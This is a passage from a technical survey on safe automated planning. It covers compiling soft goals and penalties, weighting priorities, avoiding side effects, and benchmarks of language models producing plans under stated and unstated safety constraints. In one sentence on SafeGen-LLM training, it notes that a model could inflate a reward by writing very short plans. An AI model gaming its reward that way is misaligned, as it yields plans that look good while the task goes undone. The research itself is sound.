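For each soft goal, the compiler also adds a new hard goal that only these two actions can achieve. A complete plan therefore consists of an ordinary plan, then `end`, then one collect or forgo action for each soft goal. If π′ is the complete plan that extends π, then

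c(π′) = c(π) + (sum of u(p) over the soft goals that π misses) = (sum of all u(p)) − u(π)

The sum of all the values is the same for every plan, so the cheapest π′ extends the π with the highest utility.

Suppose the administrator wants A and B off the disk. Each removal costs 1 and each backup costs 12. The soft goals are to have a copy of A on the tape, worth 30, and a copy of B on the tape, worth 10.

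| Files backed up | Cost of the actions | Cost of forgoing | Total cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 40 | 42 | −2 |
| A | 14 | 10 | 24 | 16 |
| B | 14 | 30 | 44 | −4 |
| A and B | 26 | 0 | 26 | 14 |

In every row, total cost and utility add up to 40. The best plan backs up A but not B, a choice the clean-up procedure could make only by luck.

A soft goal can also be a formula. For on-tape(A) ∨ file(A), the compiler adds a new atom and two free actions that can make the atom true after `end`. One action requires A to be on the tape, and the other requires it to be on the disk. A penalty for a condition becomes a reward for its absence, so a penalty of 10 for p ∧ q becomes a soft goal ¬(p ∧ q) worth 10.

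The collect and forgo actions need a fixed order. Otherwise, a planner with ten soft goals could finish the same plan in 10! (about 3.6 million) ways, all at the same cost. Keyder and Geffner fix the order by making the atom that marks each goal as collected or forgone a precondition of the actions for the next goal.

They tested the compilation on 180 problems from the 2008 competition's track for soft goals. The best planner with built-in support for soft goals found plans and proved them optimal for 71 of the problems. An ordinary optimal planner, HSP*₀, did so for 78 of the compiled versions. Some of that gain came from a better search algorithm, because HSP*'s soft-goal version had more or less computed an optimal plan for each subset of soft goals separately. When the planners only had to find good plans, the ordinary planner LAMA produced the best plan, or tied for it, on 97 of 110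 problems, compared with 34 for the best planner with built-in support.

### Why a penalty is not a hard constraint

Suppose the administrator now values both files equally and sets a penalty of 10 for deleting a file that has no copy. A backup still costs 12 and a removal 1.

| Files backed up | Backups | Removals | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| one | 12 | 2 | 10 | 24 |
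| both | 24 | 2 | 0 | 26 |

The lowest-cost plan deletes both files without backing them up. Its cost is 22, compared with 26 for the safe plan. A backup is worth making only if the penalty is greater than 12. If the administrator raises the penalty to 13, the destructive plan's cost rises to 28 and the planner chooses the safe plan, which still costs 26. But if the tape drive is busy and a backup costs 50, the planner will again delete the files without backing them up, although nobody has changed the rule.

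A larger penalty does not prevent file loss if the goal is hard. When the tape is full, every plan that reaches the goal loses a file, and the planner will return one of those plans even if the penalty is a billion. With a hard constraint, the planner would reject the order. To get the same result from penalties, the modeller has to make the goal soft as well, so that leaving the disk alone is a valid plan.

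Correct weights also don't help much if the planner stops before it has found an optimal plan. A plan for the compiled problem is valid even if it forgoes every soft goal. In a comparison by Benton, Do and Kambhampati, an ordinary planner did poorly on compiled soft goals. Keyder and Geffner attribute this partly to an uninformative heuristic that led the planner to forgo all of them. If a soft goal protects something valuable, the program should therefore report which soft goals its plan forgoes before it acts.

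### Preferences about the whole plan

Soft goals concern only the last state. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) extends the method to preferences about the whole sequence of states. For each preference P, the compiler adds an atom, P-violated, which the actions update through conditional effects. After `end`, collect(P) requires this atom to be false, while forgo(P) requires it to be true and adds the penalty.

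| Preference | When P-violated becomes true | When it becomes false again |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | an action makes φ false | never |
| sometime φ | at the start, if φ is false | φ becomes true |
| sometime-before φ ψ | φ becomes true and ψ has not been true before | never |
| at-most-once φ | φ becomes true for a second time | never |
| sometime-after φ ψ | φ is true and ψ is false | ψ becomes true |

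Suppose the preference for file A is "always on-tape(A) ∨ file(A)". The action remove(A) violates it if the tape holds no copy, so the compiler adds the conditional effect ¬on-tape(A) ▷ P-violated. A compiler for hard constraints would instead add on-tape(A) to the preconditions. Both use the same calculation, but the soft version lets the planner remove the file and records the violation.

Violations that exist at the start are less of a problem for soft constraints than for hard ones. If file D is already lost, Percassi and Gerevini's compiler removes the "always" preference for that file before the search and adds the preference's penalty to the cost of every plan. Since the penalty is the same for every plan, their ranking doesn't change.

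They ran seven ordinary planners on compiled versions of the 100 preference problems from the 2006 competition, and compared them with LPRPG-P, which handles preferences directly. A planner scored 1 on a problem if its plan was as good as the best one known, less than 1 if its plan was worse, and 0 if it found no plan.

| Score | Best ordinary planner | LPRPG-P |
|---|---|---|
| All preferences, five domains (of 100) | 78.5 | 69.8 |
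| All preferences, TPP domain only (of 20) | 9.7 | 18.7 |
| "Always" preferences, five domains (of 100) | 88.9 | 52.5 |
| "Always" preferences, TPP domain only (of 20) | 20.0 | 7.0 |

Overall, the compiled problems led to better plans, but LPRPG-P was slightly ahead in the Openstacks domain (19.7 against 19.3) and far ahead in TPP, where a buyer visits several markets. TPP has many soft goals, and Percassi and Gerevini note that violating these carried higher penalties in the competition's problems than violating the other preferences. LPRPG-P achieved more of the soft goals, so it did much better in total, despite doing much worse on the "always" preferences. Its plans were better by the given metric, but they would have been less safe if the "always" preferences had been safety rules.

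Optimal plans were much harder to find. Percassi and Gerevini made the problems easier by keeping only some of the preferences. Even so, the planner Fast Downward, using the simplest of three heuristics, solved 57% of the problems in the Storage domain and 24% in Rovers. The reported figures for Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel's automaton-based compiler were 25% and 17%, on a similar but not identical set of problems.

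A planner can apply a penalty before the end of the plan. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026) describes a planner that decides the order in which to apply configuration updates. Its safety rules are hard, but an administrator can also prefer one update to come before another. If the planner breaks that preference, it must add an action that applies the penalty before it can continue the plan. The penalty then counts from that step on, so the planner can compare it with the alternatives early in the search. However, several preferences share the same flag, so an update that breaks two of them at once seems to incur only one penalty.

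### How large the weights must be

Weights can reproduce a strict ranking if the penalty for each violation exceeds the combined penalties for everything ranked below it, but it is hard to find weights that are certain to be large enough.

Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *On Computing Plans with Uniform Action Costs*, give a general bound. They wanted plans whose actions all cost about the same, and needed a weight that would put this aim strictly above total cost. A plan that never returns to an earlier state has fewer actions than there are states, so its cost is at most

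(number of states) × (largest action cost)

and any weight above this product is enough. The disk example has 32 reachable states and its most expensive action costs 12, so a penalty of 385 for each lost file always outweighs the cost of the actions. In fact, anything over 12 would do. The bound is usually far too high, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of atoms. With 30 atoms, the weight could be about 13 billion. Pozanco and colleagues instead used a weight of 2 million, which they knew exceeded the cost of any plan without repeated states in their test problems.

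Their results also show that the ranking can affect how hard a problem is. An optimal planner solved 225 of 387 problems when it minimised only cost, 204 when it also used the number of different action costs to break ties, and 167 when it ranked that number above cost.

With several levels of priority, the weights multiply. *Computing Preferred Answer Sets by Meta-Interpretation in Answer Set Programming* gives a formula for answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for solutions that satisfy a set of rules. If there are m soft constraints with weights of at most w, the weights on level n are multiplied by f(n), where f(1) = 1 and

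f(n) = f(n − 1) · m · w + 1

For ten constraints with weights of up to 5, the factors for the first four levels are 1, 51, 2,551 and 127,551. *An Abstract View on Optimizations in Propositional Frameworks* (2022) uses the actual sum of the weights on each level, plus 1. If the lowest level has only four constraints of weight 1, a factor of 5 is enough for the next level.

Weld and Etzioni's ranking needs three levels above the cost of the actions. Suppose no sensible plan costs more than 100 and there are three files to compress again at the end:

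| What the plan violates | Penalty | What the penalty has to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| restore, for one file | 101 | 100 for the actions |
| the goal | 404 | 303 for all three restore constraints, plus 100 |
| dont-disturb, for one file | 808 | 404 for the goal, plus 303, plus 100 |

With these numbers, an optimal planner leaves files uncompressed if it has to, but gives up the goal rather than delete a file that has no copy. The penalties are correct only for three files. With 10,000 files, the restore penalties alone could add up to more than a million, and the penalties for four uncompressed files would outweigh a goal worth 404.

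It is therefore safer to keep dont-disturb constraints as preconditions and use weights only for requirements that may be traded off against one another. A solver with built-in priority levels also avoids the calculation. *The DLV System for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* describes such a solver. The modeller assigns each soft constraint a level, and the solver minimises violations on the highest level first.

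### Penalties for breaking a policy

Tummala and Inclezan use such levels for agents that follow AOPL policies. They add statements of the form penalty(r, p), which give the agent p penalty points for each time step in which it breaks rule r. A longer violation therefore adds more points, unlike with an "always" preference in PDDL3. Penalties can also depend on how serious the violation is. In their traffic example, a car on a slow road gets 1 point for exceeding the speed limit by less than 10 mph and 3 points for exceeding it by 20 mph or more.

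In an emergency, the agent's controller has it minimise travel time first and penalties second. Otherwise, the order is reversed. On one trip, the emergency plan took 30 time units and incurred 15 penalty points, while the other plan took 67 time units and incurred none.

An agent in emergency mode considers penalties only when two plans take the same time, so a penalty alone cannot stop it from choosing a faster plan that endangers a pedestrian. Tummala and Inclezan therefore gave the rules about pedestrians and school buses a penalty of 50, which serves only as a label, and added a hard constraint that excludes any plan with that penalty. For dilemmas in which every option harms someone, they suggest replacing the hard constraint with a soft one that ranks above both time and ordinary penalties.

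One of their test scenarios shows how narrow this protection is. Pedestrians are crossing at the next junction, and the speed limit on the way there is 25 mph. Under the emergency plan, the car drives to the junction at 85 mph, stops for the pedestrians and then continues. Their earlier system, which ignored the policy in its Risky mode, would have driven on without stopping. The hard constraint requires the car to stop, but speeding towards the crossing only adds penalty points, which rank below time.

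### Side effects nobody listed

All these methods require someone to specify in advance what is worth protecting. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) looks for ways to limit damage that nobody has listed, and defines three kinds of side effect.

A fluent is an atom whose truth value can change, and a fluent side effect is a change in that value that the goal does not specify. The planner minimises the number of these changes, which amounts to giving every atom outside the goal its own restore constraint with a weight of 1. Klassen and colleagues compute such a plan with Keyder and Geffner's compilation. After the plan reaches the goal, a zero-cost action records each atom that still has its original value, and an action with a cost of 1 records each atom that has changed.

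Counting changes this way gives the wrong answer for the disk. Every plan removes A and B, as the administrator asked, so those removals do not distinguish one plan from another. The plan that saves both files also puts two new copies on the tape. This gives it two more side effects than the destructive plan, so the planner would choose to lose the files. Klassen and colleagues point out that the definition does not separate harmful changes from harmless ones, although a modeller could give some atoms more weight than others.

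A goal side effect occurs when another agent could reach some goal before the plan but can't reach it afterwards. Suppose the owner of A may later want the file on the disk and can retrieve it from the tape. Deleting A without a copy makes that goal impossible, but backing it up first keeps the goal reachable. The planner now prefers to back up both files, although no rule requires copies. Somebody still has to list the goals that other agents might have, and can give each one a weight. If the weights are the probabilities that the next agent to act will have each goal, the best plan is the one least likely to make that agent's goal unreachable.

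A policy side effect occurs when another agent's existing way of reaching a goal stops working. If the owner of A has a script that opens the file directly from the disk, even the safe plan breaks it, because the script doesn't retrieve the file first. A plan that makes a goal unreachable also breaks every method of reaching it, but a plan can break one method while the goal remains reachable by another.

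Klassen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot truck that leaves oil wherever it drives, on a grid where animals cannot enter oily cells. If the truck takes the direct route to its factory, a beaver can reach neither a tree nor some wood, and a raccoon can't reach a fountain. The truck can clean at most three cells. With a better plan, only one of the three goals becomes unreachable, but two of the animals' original routes are blocked, so the raccoon has to take a detour to the fountain.

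To compile policy side effects, they regress the other agent's goal through the last steps of its plan. The free action is possible if the current state allows the agent to finish from any point in that plan. Goal side effects need a more elaborate compilation, because the planner has to find out what the other agents could still do:

1. The planner reaches its own goal, and an action called `clone` stores a copy of the state.
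2. The planner tries to reach one of the other agents' goals, using only that agent's actions.
3. It records success at no cost, or failure at the price of that goal's weight.
4. A reset action restores the stored state, and the planner tries the next goal.

The compiled plan includes the other agents' actions, but the program never carries them out. All the original actions have zero cost, so making a backup can't outweigh losing a file, unlike in the example with penalties of 10. The planner will add any number of extra steps to avoid a single side effect.

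Klassen and colleagues tested the three versions on small problems from four domains. Added up over the ten distinct problems, the results were:

| What the planner minimised | Unrequested changes | Broken plans of other agents (of 52) | Unreachable goals of other agents (of 27) | Planning time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary plan cost | 77 | 40 | 6 | 0.4–0.5 s |
| unrequested changes | 50 | 33 | 4 | 6–20 s |
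| broken plans | – | 11 | – | 5–10 s |
| unreachable goals | – | – | 1 | 14–97 s |

Minimising changes did little for the other agents. In one problem, the resulting plan even blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable. The planner protected other agents' plans and goals much better when it minimised damage to them directly, but planning took at least ten times as long. Compiling could also be slow, because the program grounded the actions first. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in a storage problem by adding irrelevant ones, compilation time rose from about 1 second to about 50.

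It matters whose abilities the planner protects. Some earlier methods for learning agents preserve only the agent's own ability to reach other goals. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't.

Their method considers only what the next agent could do immediately after the plan ends, so it can miss a loss that appears only after several further goals. It also assumes that the other agents wait until the plan is finished. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with agents that act at the same time, whose actions may be harmless alone but cause damage in combination. A supervising program penalises the group for such damage and divides the penalty among the agents, so each can plan separately. Each agent's task still takes strict priority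 over reducing its share of the penalty.

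## Language models as planners under safety constraints

Every method so far needs someone to write the actions, the goal and the constraints in a formal language. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text, accepts instructions in ordinary English. The administrator could type "get the disk below 90 GB and don't lose anything", and the model would reply with a list of commands. But it doesn't search through states the way a planner does, and nothing about how it works guarantees that the commands are executable, reach the goal or keep the files.

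### What the formal tools can guarantee

One way to get a guarantee is to let the model write the plan and have a validator such as VAL execute it on a PDDL description. If the model proposes remove(A), remove(B), the validator reports a violation after the first step, and the program can send this report to the model and ask for another plan. Any plan that the validator accepts satisfies the constraints in the description. But the model may never produce an acceptable plan, even if one exists.

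Another way is to have the model describe the planning problem in PDDL and let an ordinary planner solve it. The planner can find a safe plan or prove that there is none, but only for the problem as the model described it. For example, if the model leaves out that each backup overwrites the previous one, neither the planner nor a validator that uses the same description will detect that a plan loses a file.

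Engineers can also train the model on a validator's verdicts so that it writes acceptable plans more often. Training does not guarantee that any single plan is acceptable, so the validator is still needed when the model is in use, though the model should need fewer attempts.

In all these arrangements, the formal tools can enforce only stated constraints, so the model has to recognise any unstated danger itself. Researchers have tested this ability separately from the ability to obey stated constraints.

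### Obeying a stated constraint

*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator of test problems with stated constraints. Like the generator behind the 280 problems for the lifted compilers, it adds PDDL3 constraints that a problem's shortest plan violates. It also checks that the problem remains solvable and that no constraint makes another redundant. In one example, an agent must cross a grid of rooms to reach a red ball, which takes 4 actions. The generator then requires that a green door stay locked, that the agent visit a certain room, and that a box be in another room at some point after that visit. With these constraints, the shortest plan has 14 actions.

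The generator translates each problem into English, and the model has to reply with a shortest plan. The program checks the reply by compiling the constraints away with a lifted version of TCORE and running a validator on the result.

In October 2025, Mantenoglou and colleagues reported results for five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: o3, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of them got worse as the number of constraints grew. These are the results for o3, a model OpenAI released earlier that year, on problems about stacking blocks:

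| Constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest plan found | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on 30 problems. A safe plan with one unnecessary step counts as a failure, which is stricter than safety requires. But most of the models didn't find a valid plan of any length for most problems with ten constraints.

Every added constraint also tends to make the plan longer, so the test doesn't show that the models have trouble with constraints themselves. Some of the errors were unrelated to the constraints. In the example with the red ball, o3 tried to pick up a box that the agent wasn't facing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to put an object down while facing a door. Only R1's plan failed because it left out a constraint, the one about where the box had to be.

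In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, from the same month, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested one-sentence constraints one at a time. They wrote 100 by hand for each of two domains, stacking blocks and searching a house for a coin. Some resemble safety rules, such as a limit on the height of every stack, while others change the initial situation or the goal. They used VAL to check the models' plans against human-written PDDL. A later revision added Gemini-3-Flash, a model from the end of 2025.

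| Correct plans (%) | Blocks, no constraint | Blocks, one constraint | Coin, no constraint | Coin, one constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98 | 59 | 93 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 54 | 89 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 92 | 48 | 84 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 47 | 8 | 76 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 28 | 96 | 52 |

On average, a constraint roughly halves the number of correct plans, but the loss ranges from about 40% for Gemini-3-Flash to more than 80% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning. The halving is therefore less consistent than Huang and colleagues say.

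Some of their constraints make the problem unsolvable, for example when no stack may be higher than one block and the goal is to put one block on another. One error they list is that models wrote plans for unsolvable problems. A validator would reject such a plan but would not show that no valid plan exists.

### Inferring a danger that nobody stated

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 robot planning tasks released in April 2026. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal, but the child could reach it there. A longer plan avoids this by putting the knife in a drawer.

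Each task has a counter d for danger, which starts at 0. A dangerous action a has a condition c and an increment δ, and its conditional effect is

if c is true when a begins, then d becomes d + δ

In the knife example, the action a is placing the knife on the table and the condition c is child_near(table). A plan is safe only if it is executable, reaches the goal and leaves the counter d at 0. The language model receives the actions, the goal and the initial state in PDDL, including the fact child_near(table). It doesn't receive the counter or the conditions that increase it.

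Zhang and colleagues kept a task only if planning programs had found both a safe and an unsafe plan for it, so an ordinary planner with access to the hidden conditions can solve these tasks. The benchmark therefore measures whether a language model can work out the missing safety rule from context and act on it.

They tested 23 models on the 1,044 hardest tasks and accessed the proprietary ones in November 2025. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview was the best planner. It failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, had the best safety record, but nearly one in five of its valid plans was still dangerous. The researchers selected these tasks because seven models had done badly on them, so the rates would probably be lower on a typical sample.

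GPT-5 produced a safe plan for 87% of the tasks with physical dangers, such as burns or collisions, but for only 64% of those where a plan could violate privacy or social norms. In one such task, a delivery robot should wait instead of interrupting a church service. When Zhang and colleagues added as many as 64 irrelevant actions to a task description, GPT-5-mini still produced valid plans almost every time, but its share of safe plans fell by 23 percentage points.

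Some of the verdicts are debatable. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the danger conditions. At least one person reviewed each task, and the reviewers rejected about a third of those that had passed the automatic checks. In one task that passed this review, pouring cleaning fluid on a rag before wiping a television counts as dangerous because the rag might drip, while spraying the screen directly counts as safe. Someone else might reverse that judgement, since fluid sprayed on a screen can also run into the casing.

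### Planning ability times danger avoidance

A model can fail to produce a safe plan because it can't plan or because it doesn't recognise the danger. To separate the two causes, Zhang and colleagues also measured whether a plan avoids danger regardless of whether it works. If an action's precondition is false, their checker makes it true and continues. For example, if a plan puts the knife in a drawer without opening it first, the checker opens the drawer and records that the plan kept the knife away from the child. They call the share of plans that pass this test safety intention (SI). If F is the share of tasks with a valid plan and S the share with a valid and safe one, they found that

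S ≈ F × SI

One would expect this if producing valid plans and avoiding danger were independent abilities. A model that produces a valid plan for half of the tasks and avoids the danger in half would then produce a plan that is both valid and safe for a quarter of them.

| Model | Valid plan (F) | Avoids danger (SI) | F × SI | Valid and safe (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
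| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% | 71.3% | about 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 50.3% | 46.8% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 27.3% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.2% | 47.2% | 25.1% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Across all 23 models, the product explains 99% of the variation in S, but part of this fit is automatic. If a model nearly always produces a valid plan, S and SI measure almost the same thing, and if it almost never does, both S and the product are close to zero. The ten models with valid plans on 20% to 75% of the tasks are a better test, and for them the product is 3 to 8 points higher than S. This is probably because the safe plan usually needs an extra action, so a weak planner is more likely to get the dangerous plan right.

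The rough formula still helps predict what happens as models get larger. Among the 18 open models tested, a tenfold increase in size added about 27 points to F but only 4.5 to SI. Larger models therefore produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked. For the same reason, they also produced more dangerous plans that worked. Llama-3.2-3B wrote a valid but dangerous plan for only 0.5% of the tasks because its plans rarely worked, compared with 31% for Llama-3.1-405B and 43% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning.

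Only GPT-5 at high effort, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview had an SI above 70%. All three are proprietary reasoning models, but neither property alone seems to be enough. The open reasoning models stayed below 57%, and so did the two proprietary models that Zhang and colleagues tested without reasoning. The researchers could not determine why the three models scored higher, because the companies disclose little about their training.

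### When the model writes the PDDL

A validator could catch every danger in DESPITE if its description contained the hidden conditions. A language model could write that description. Huang and colleagues tested this with the same constraints. In one variant, the model wrote the PDDL for the whole problem at once. In another, it first wrote the PDDL without the constraint and then edited it to add the constraint. They also tried PDDL3, which they compiled with TCORE. The results below are for the block problems, with up to three attempts per model to correct errors that the software reported.

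| Correct plans (%) | PDDL, no constraint | PDDL, constraint written at once | PDDL, constraint added by editing | PDDL3, constraint added by editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97 | 60 | 76 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 46 | 56 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 69 | 42 | 44 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 70 | 23 | 27 | 24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29 | 20 | 24 | 24 |

Editing worked better than writing everything at once. For Gemini-3-Flash, editing also worked better than asking for a plan directly (76% correct versus 59%). Most of the other models gained little or did worse, and in the coin domain none of the five models did better by writing PDDL.

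A small example shows why constraints are hard to write in ordinary PDDL. Suppose the agent must visit the corridor before the pantry. The correct version by Huang and colleagues needs a new atom that records the visit, and an extra effect and precondition for the action of moving. TCORE generates essentially the same additions from one line of PDDL3:

```
(sometime-before (at pantry) (at corridor))
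```

The models made more syntax errors with PDDL3, even though one would expect them to do better with it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models had seen little PDDL3 in training. Once the models could correct their syntax errors, most of the gap disappeared for all of them except DeepSeek-R1.

Syntax errors do little harm because the software stops and reports them. The errors that remained after correction were mostly errors of meaning, such as a missing constraint or atom. A planner accepts such a description and solves the wrong problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, 94.4% of GPT-4o's descriptions for an earlier benchmark, Planetarium, were solvable, but only 24.8% had the same meaning as the original text. A planner could therefore have returned a plan for a different problem in about 70% of cases. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes,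 but the results for Gemini-3-Flash suggest that the mistakes haven't disappeared.

Huang and colleagues could detect wrong descriptions by comparing them with correct ones, but the administrator has no correct ones. It is therefore safer for a person to write the actions and hard constraints once, in the domain file, and let the model translate only the goal of each new order. A mistranslated goal could then make the program do the wrong job, but the hard constraints would still prevent it from deleting a file that has no copy. The list of files on the disk and the tape should come from the system itself, since a wrong initial state can also hide a violation.

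Some rules, such as a request to keep the directories tidy, are too vague to write as a formula. A tool called U-Define therefore uses a formal checker for hard rules and a language model for soft ones. A formal checker gives the same verdict every time, while Zhang and colleagues warn that language models used as judges can be inconsistent. An occasional wrong verdict matters less for a soft rule, which a plan may violate anyway.

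### Training on a validator's verdicts

Asking a model to correct its plan repeatedly takes time, and a weak model may never succeed. In *SafeGen-LLM* (February 2026), Fan, Xu and colleagues therefore used a validator to train the model. They generated problems in four domains: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, moving objects with a two-armed robot, and tightening nuts. They added PDDL3 constraints, solved the problems with the planner OPTIC, and kept only the plans that the validator, VAL, accepted.

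The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate the accepted plans. In the second, it wrote several plans for the same problem, and VAL sorted each one into a category. From worst to best, these were:

1. a plan that VAL could not read
2. a plan that broke a safety constraint
3. a plan with a false precondition
4. a plan that missed the goal
5. a successful plan

Each category has its own range of rewards, so a plan that breaks a constraint always scores lower than one that merely misses the goal. Within the range, a plan earns more if it gets further before it fails. Fan and colleagues divide the number of steps before the failure by the length of OPTIC's plan. If they divided by the length of the model's own plan, the model could raise its score by writing very short plans. The training method, called GRPO, then compares each plan's reward with the average for the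 same problem,

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

and makes plans with a positive advantage more likely.

They trained two models on all four domains and tested each on 50 new problems per domain. The better one, Qwen3-14B, gave these results:

| Qwen3-14B, average of four domains | Successful plans | Plans that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 11.5% |
| After imitation | 87% | 4% |
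| After GRPO | 95.5% | 0.5% |

The constraint violations before training understate the problem, because most of the plans failed for other reasons before VAL could find one.

Fan and colleagues also give only weak evidence for their claim that their model outperforms frontier models. They compared it with GPT-5 Nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, from August 2025. GPT-5 Nano solved 18% of the block problems and 20% of the ferry problems, but 94% of those with the two-armed robot. In a separate test of running time, the larger GPT-5.2 solved all 96 difficult problems. OPTIC solved 46% of the same block problems and 65% of the robot problems within five minutes. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that language models could help where search is too slow. On smaller problems, however, LexiCon's symbolic tools took only about a tenth as long as the language models.

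They also describe the results as generalisation across domains. The test problems were new, but all came from the four domains used in training, so the results don't show how the model would handle constraints in a domain it wasn't trained on, such as the disk.

*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same approach to models small enough to run on a robot's own computer, with stricter selection of training problems. It includes a problem only if one plan reaches the goal but violates the constraint and another reaches the goal without violating it. Otherwise, a model could learn to reach the goal while ignoring the constraint.

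They checked whether this selection helps by training Qwen3-4B on three sets of equal size, using imitation only, and testing it on 200 prompts:

| Training problems | Successful plans | Plans that reached the goal | Of these, plans that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| no constraints | 3.5% | 17.5% | 80% |
| constraints, half of which changed the plan | 53% | 56% | 5.4% |
| only constraints that changed the plan | 59% | 59.5% | 0.8% |

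Training with constraints clearly matters, but the evidence for the stricter selection is weaker. The 5.4% and 0.8% figures represent six unsafe plans and one, and the confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap.

After GRPO, Xu and colleagues compared their models with two large ones that had no special training:

| Result (% of 200 prompts) | Success | False precondition | Broken constraint | Other failure |
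|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5 | 73.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.0 | 55.5 | 0.0 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 70.5 | 25.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-8B, trained | 74.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 76.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The two large models had almost no recorded constraint violations, but most of their plans were never checked for them. The verifier checks constraints only in plans that first pass a precondition test. Only 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans passed that test, and nearly all of those also satisfied the constraint. Both models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, which probably lowered their scores a great deal. Xu and colleagues conclude that size alone can't replace this kind of training, but they showed this only for models that answer immediately.

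When the constraints were stated, the models failed mostly because their plans could not be executed. In DESPITE, where the danger was not stated, the best planners failed almost only on safety. Training on a validator's verdicts addresses the execution failures, but it can't be expected to prevent the safety failures, because a validator can't check for a danger that is missing from the description it is given.

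Both groups also combined their trained models with SafePilot, a program that returns the validator's error report to the model and prompts it for a new plan. Without training, Qwen3-14B produced an acceptable plan for 25% of Fan and colleagues' problems, even with repeated corrections. After training, it did so for 97.5%, usually on the first attempt. On SLoSa's problems, the trained Llama-8B produced an acceptable plan for 77.5% within three rounds. For the remaining problems, the program has to reject the order or call an ordinary planner, which may find a plan.

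Xu and colleagues also tried the whole system on a small robot arm that stacks blocks. In 30 trials, the verifier accepted 19 plans by the model trained with GRPO, and the arm completed 14 of them. The other five failed because the arm placed a block inaccurately or could not reach the top of the stack.

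## What a safe plan does not guarantee

A verifier can accept a plan that then fails in practice, as happened with Xu and colleagues' robot arm. Passing every check means that the plan violates none of the stated constraints, provided that the initial state is as described, every action has exactly the listed effects, and nothing else changes the world. Any of these conditions can be false, but most have a partial remedy.

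### Learning a model that errs on the safe side

A forgotten effect can make a destructive plan look harmless, whether a person or a language model wrote the description. One remedy is to learn the descriptions from recordings of real executions. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, developed an algorithm that does this without ever predicting a wrong outcome, provided its assumptions hold. They call a learned model safe if it meets this condition for every state s and action a:

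if the model allows a in s, then a is really possible in s and leads to exactly the state the model predicts

When the program carries out a plan made with such a model, it passes through the predicted states, so a constraint that holds in the model also holds in reality. The model may still rule out actions that would have been fine.

The algorithm looks at each recorded action a, with the state s before it and the state s′ after it, and draws four conclusions:

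- A literal that is false in s is not a precondition of a.
- A literal that is false in s′ is not the result of any effect whose condition was true in s.
- A literal that is false in s and true in s′ is the result of some effect whose condition was true in s.
- A condition that was false in s did not cause any of the changes, so the algorithm rules it out as the condition for those results.

The last conclusion assumes that an action can't bring about the same result under two different conditions.

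For example, the command purge(f) deletes file f from the disk and, if the tape is writable, from the tape too. The algorithm is not given this description, but it is given the fact that no effect of the command depends on more than one literal. A technician runs the command several times on a worthless test file, A, and restores A between runs.

| Run | Before purge(A) | After purge(A) | Where the learned model then allows purge(A) |
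|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A on disk and tape, tape protected | A on tape only | only in the state before run 1 |
| 2 | A on disk only, tape writable | A nowhere | only in the states before runs 1 and 2 |
| 3 | A on disk only, tape protected | A nowhere | whenever A is on the disk, unless the tape is writable and holds A |
| 4 | A on disk and tape, tape writable | A nowhere | whenever A is on the disk |

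After three runs, the algorithm has never seen purge delete a tape copy. But it also hasn't seen the command run on a writable tape that held one, so it can't rule out that a writable tape is dangerous. It therefore adds the precondition

¬on-tape(A) ∨ ¬writable

In run 4 the copy disappears, and "writable" is the only remaining explanation. The algorithm replaces the precondition with the conditional effect writable ▷ ¬on-tape(A), so the model now matches the real command. Someone had to destroy a copy to learn this, but it could be a copy of a test file, because the algorithm can also learn action schemas that apply to every file.

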